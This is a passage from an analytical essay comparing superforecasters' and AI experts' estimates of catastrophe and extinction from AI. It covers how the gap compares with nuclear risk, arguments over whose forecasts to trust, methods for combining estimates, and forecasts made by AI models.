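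Karger also raised the possibility that views about AI affect the estimates for all three risks. Someone who expects AI to help people make pathogens, or to make nuclear war more likely, would reasonably give high estimates for AI, biological and nuclear risk. If such expectations raised the specialists' biological and nuclear figures, the similar ratios would be weaker evidence that the gap has a general cause.

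### How much is left for AI to explain?

AI differs most clearly from nuclear weapons in how the gap changes over time. The gap here is the specialists' median divided by the superforecasters', using the AI figures that Hadshar reports.

| Ratio gap | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Extinction from AI | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
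| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 20 | 12 | 7.4 |

For nuclear catastrophe, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is about 2 at every date. Nuclear weapons already exist, so nobody has to forecast when they will become dangerous. With AI, the groups also disagreed about when the danger would arrive, which affects forecasts for 2030 much more than forecasts for 2100.

Even by 2100, the ratio between specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts is nearly three times as large for AI catastrophe as for nuclear catastrophe. If a general difference between the two groups accounts for a factor of 2, as it might for nuclear weapons, about 60% of the AI catastrophe gap on a logarithmic scale must be explained by something specific to AI. If the general factor is 3.8, as for engineered pathogens, only about a quarter must be. AI experts' knowledge of the technology could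 explain the rest, as could a stronger tendency for worried people to go into AI than into nuclear policy.

Superforecasters' lack of familiarity with AI could plausibly explain part of the remainder too. They earned their records largely on geopolitics, and most have known about nuclear weapons all their lives. They came much closer to the specialists on nuclear catastrophe than on AI catastrophe, as we would expect if they had given AI too little thought. But the two groups disagreed about nuclear extinction despite this familiarity, so spending more time on AI might not lead them to agree about extinction from AI either.

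The comparison can't test the effect of payment, because nobody could earn money for being right about any of these disasters. It does offer a small check on whether specialists copied their estimates from Ord's book, which covers all three risks. The nuclear specialists, at least, didn't get their number from him. His estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 is 0.1%, which is close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction and less than a fifth of the nuclear specialists'. For engineered pathogens and AI, his estimates are about three times the specialists'.

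## Whose estimate deserves more weight?

Neither group has shown that it can judge the risk of extinction from AI, so neither group's estimate deserves all the weight. Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but AI experts have predicted AI's progress more accurately. Giving each group between a quarter and three quarters of the weight would put the risk at roughly 0.6% to 2.3% by 2100. The true risk could be well outside that range, because both groups may have made the same mistakes.

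People can be tempted to decide which group to trust after seeing the estimates, as Rodriguez admitted in the interview with Karger. Before the XPT, Rodriguez would have been excited to hear from superforecasters. After learning that their estimates were lower than Rodriguez's own, Rodriguez wanted to give the experts more weight, but was suspicious of that reaction.

### The case for the superforecasters

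The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Philip Tetlock began testing forecasts because he noticed, in the 1980s, how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war. Their disagreement made it unclear what "expert" meant. By scoring forecasts, Tetlock could find people with good judgement without first deciding whose theory was right. Superforecasters are the people who scored best. They practise turning vague opinions into probabilities, and few of them have a job or a cause that depends on AI being dangerous.

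In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger of engineered pandemics. He had a practical reason to choose between the groups, because the XPT specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. Clancy put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four. His three reasons concern biological risk or catastrophes in general, but they would apply to AI too.

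- People who predicted other participants' forecasts well gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the best predictors probably understood their opponents' arguments best.
- People who feared AI also feared things that have nothing to do with it. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural event such as an asteroid strike would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists go and study catastrophes, but sees no reason why optimists would take up forecasting and do well at it.
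- The few available comparisons of track records slightly favour superforecasters. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at guessing the effects of development programmes two to nine years later, but superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. And in a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, experts' central estimates implied 2.75 attacks with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. There was apparently one.

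None of these is strong evidence. A participant with a low estimate could have predicted the superforecasters well by assuming that others thought the same way. The comparison of natural risks grouped people by how worried they were about AI, and experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median estimates for natural extinction. People who underrate upheavals can do well in forecasting tournaments, because most of the questions cover short periods. And if attacks occur independently and the experts' estimate of 2.75 was exactly right, a decade would still have one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

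Even the superforecasters' best-known victory over experts may partly reflect how the forecasts were combined. A reader of the XPT's results objected that the amateurs' forecasts in that competition went through the Good Judgment Project's own algorithm, while the experts used a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, with too few trades to work well. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger cautiously summarized ordinary people's forecasts as being as accurate as experts' in some domains, or maybe more accurate.

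The superforecasters have a modest advantage because they have no stake in AI. One reader argued that AI safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. Another replied that AI developers have just as much reason to play the risk down. The XPT's AI experts included both groups, so it is hard to say which way their interests would have pushed the median.

### The case for the AI experts

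Karger told Rodriguez that it would make sense to prefer the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it. Superforecasters have been accurate on regular geopolitical questions in regular times, but in that case their record may no longer be a good guide.

Events since 2022 support this argument. The XPT's experts were less wrong than its superforecasters about AI's test scores, and Todd found the same ranking in forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly because forecasting techniques that work well everywhere else seem to fail there. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and it did so in September. One such miss proves little,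 since one in 20 of the events to which good forecasters give a 5% chance should happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of a problem, though Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is one.

Some XPT participants also doubted the quality of the superforecasters' answers. One believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster even though they had no record as one. Another remembered forecasts that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and an answer of fewer than 100 for the number of people who will live in the future. These are anecdotes, and the people who gave these answers may not have been superforecasters. Using the median also limits the effect of a few careless answers.

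The superforecasters and the experts read the same surveys and spent months on the same teams, so each group heard the other's arguments. A defender of the superforecasters can therefore argue that their 0.38% already accounts for the experts' evidence, with the weight they thought it deserved. A defender of the experts can say the same about their estimate and the superforecasters' objections. Someone outside both groups has to judge which one assessed the other's arguments better, because the forecasts alone don't show that.

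A reader could also trust the experts on what AI will be able to do but not on whether governments would contain a dangerous system, and much of the disagreement is about the second question.

### The case for trusting neither

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on either group's figures. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think none of them works for extinction from AI.

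A forecaster can support an estimate with past cases. Car insurers do this, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimates by 20%. Tetlock has defended using past cases even for events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock thinks this can also work for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may work for geopolitics, but say that extinction from AI is much less like anything that has happened.

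A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust a large impact would raise. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. If an excellent election forecaster announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start to expect aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think a record on elections is equally weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction from AI.

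Narayanan and Kapoor also point to how widely the estimates vary within each group. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter gave 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. Choosing a group therefore leaves open which of its members to believe. If they had to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would still prefer the superforecasters, because trained forecasters did better than specialists in earlier research.

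Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy and would apply even if someone's guess happened to be right. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions, and that governments should choose policies that make sense for a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so the policies should be good ones in that case too. This reply is fair, since people who bear a risk they never agreed to can also ask for a justification.

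Another reader pointed out that forecasts of extinction from AI already include guesses about precautions. Astronomers can say how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it, but there is no similar baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. Some XPT participants gave low estimates because they expected regulators to step in. If a government cited those estimates as a reason not to regulate, it would remove part of what made them low.

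Harford (2026) makes a different complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*: even an accurate number might not help much. He suggests that people often make predictions to start a conversation, get attention or build a reputation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford also retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company with the wrong products. Similarly, a government could know that the risk from AI was exactly 1% and still not know whether to worry about cyberattacks, engineered viruses or a loss of control.

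### Can a government do without a number?

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that every decision about AI implies a probability. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost the world four trillion dollars and cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its current level. If a government will spend up to five million dollars to save a life, eight billion lives are worth 40 quadrillion dollars. If the risk is p, the restriction is worth 0.01 × p × 40 quadrillion dollars, or p × 400 trillion, which exceeds its cost when p is above 1%. The restriction is worth 12 trillion dollars by the experts' estimate and about 1.5 trillion by the superforecasters'. A government that weighs costs in this way and rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below 1%.

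Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining Metaculus, makes this reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that "negligible" is also an estimate, and a vague one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean.

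Hickman also argues that numbers let people track how a danger changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 28 January it was 45%, and on 11 February it rose to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but the users were predicting an event about a year away at most and could watch troop movements.

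Another of her examples shows, probably by accident, that putting numbers on beliefs makes inconsistencies easier to notice. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so their current estimate should be at least ten times higher. Nobody could have noticed the mistake if they had said only that the risk was "tiny" and that an attack would make them "more concerned".

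Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that justifying a restriction on AI requires estimating how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, as well as the risk itself, and that the reduction is at least as hard to estimate. If restricting AI makes extinction more likely, a higher estimate of the danger is a reason not to restrict it. The argument that decisions imply probabilities is right, but it mainly shows that refusing to state a probability is no safer than stating one, and it doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate.

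### Combining the two estimates

The simplest way to use both groups' estimates is to average 0.38% and 3%, which gives 1.69%. This is the right calculation for someone who thinks that one of the groups is correct and that each is equally likely to be right.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.0038 to 1, and the experts' 3% is odds of 0.0309 to 1. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0109 to 1, or a probability of about 1.1%. This method suits someone who thinks both groups are estimating the same thing, and that each is as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor.

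Either method can give one group more weight.

| Weight on superforecasters | Weight on AI experts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

If the two groups' estimates are weighted by Clancy's three-to-one preference for superforecasters, the average is 1.0%, well over twice the superforecasters' own estimate. The average would stay close to their estimate only if the experts' higher one were almost certainly wrong. Counting all 117 people who answered the question equally would also give superforecasters about three quarters of the weight, but only because the organisers recruited more of them.

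The choice of method for combining estimates matters much more when the estimates are further apart. If one person says one in a billion and another says 10%, the average is 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 95,000. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and seven XPT participants answered zero for AI.

Someone making a decision usually needs the mean estimate of the risk, even when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The risk is probably only 0.1%, but the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Bates, however, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty is this wide. He calculates a risk of about 1.6% that AI gets out of control and causes a catastrophe, but thinks it more useful to say that the risk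 is probably below 3%.

Combining estimates reduces only the errors that the groups don't share. Suppose each group is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If their errors are independent, the geometric mean of their estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the factor is still about nine. The correlation could well be high, since both groups answered in percentages, saw the same seven earlier estimates and had never witnessed anything like human extinction.

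Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. In a Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI systems in the summer of 2026, a team of the ten best systems scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems scored 12.08 points below them (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus could identify the good systems from their scores, but nobody can identify good forecasters of extinction this way.

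As Karger warned, the truth need not lie between the two groups' figures. If each group has evidence that the other lacks, the combined estimate can be higher or lower than both. If both groups started from the 0.03% that humanity's survival record suggests, the superforecasters' evidence multiplied their odds by about 11, and the experts' evidence multiplied theirs by about 93. Combining the evidence would then multiply the odds by more than 1,000, which gives a risk of 26%. If both groups instead started from 10% and their evidence lowered their estimates, the same calculation gives 0.1%. Neither result is realistic, because the groups shared much of their evidence during the tournament. But averaging the two figures doesn't show whether the groups' evidence is a reason for more worry or less.

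### What AI forecasters add

Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also published estimates by AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) asks four leading models for the probability of various disasters and reports the median. These are AIRO's first forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, alongside earlier forecasts by humans.

| Median probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
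|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' forecasts are more than twice the LEAP experts' for 2050 and 2100, and close to those of the XPT's AI experts. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. Three of them must therefore have been at least 4.5%, so the lowest was an outlier.

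The argument for listening to AI systems is that they have become very good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters on the institute's standard test. Parity means that the difference in their scores is too small to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. But the Metaculus contest used live competitors, and the professionals' lead over the ten best systems was also too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

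AI does as well as superforecasters on such questions, which is a good reason to trust it about as much as them on next year's election or oil price, but this doesn't show that either can forecast extinction. Alexander says the unsolved problem is learning how AI's success declines on less traditional questions. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI on "what if" forecasts, and it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

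Parity also weakens the argument for deferring to superforecasters because of their record. Someone who trusts a short-run record should now trust AI models about as much, and the models' estimate for 2100 is nearly six times that of the XPT's superforecasters. Some of the difference may reflect four years of rapid progress in AI. Still, forecasters with similar scores on ordinary questions can evidently give very different estimates for 2100.

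The models are unlikely to be an independent check on the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it could easily find the XPT's figures. The models' training text also includes years of argument about AI risk. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may have similar faults. Each model lists the main sources behind its forecast, so the institute could check how often the models relied on earlier surveys. The institute describes the project as a supplement to human forecasts, which seems about right.

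AIRO may be most useful for smaller disasters. It also forecasts harms such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford notes that people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones.

### When the choice changes a decision

Karger declined to tell Rodriguez which group to trust. He suggested working out a decision twice, once assuming a 0.3% risk and once assuming 3%. If the answer is the same, the decision-maker doesn't need to choose between the groups. If the answer changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in it and say so.

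In Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth the risk, the answer can depend on whose forecasts are used. Under the specialists' forecasts of extinction from engineered pandemics, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy preferred the superforecasters' forecasts but allowed a one in four chance that the specialists were right, an even chance that the danger depended on new discoveries, and an even chance that faster science couldn't also speed up the defences. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk. He concluded that governments and donors should usually treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pay for both.

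The choice of group often doesn't matter for spending on AI risk. Both groups in the XPT gave AI the largest share of any extra money or researchers. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there. This would also explain why they put nuclear risk first in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

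This agreement is only about priorities. Participants were dividing a fixed sum, so even someone who thought every risk was tiny had to put the money somewhere. Their answers also date from 2022, and the case for giving AI the next dollar weakens as spending on it grows. People who agree about extra research money may still disagree about costly restrictions. The four-trillion-dollar restriction is worth its cost at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A restriction with the same effect that cost one trillion dollars would be worth it on either estimate.
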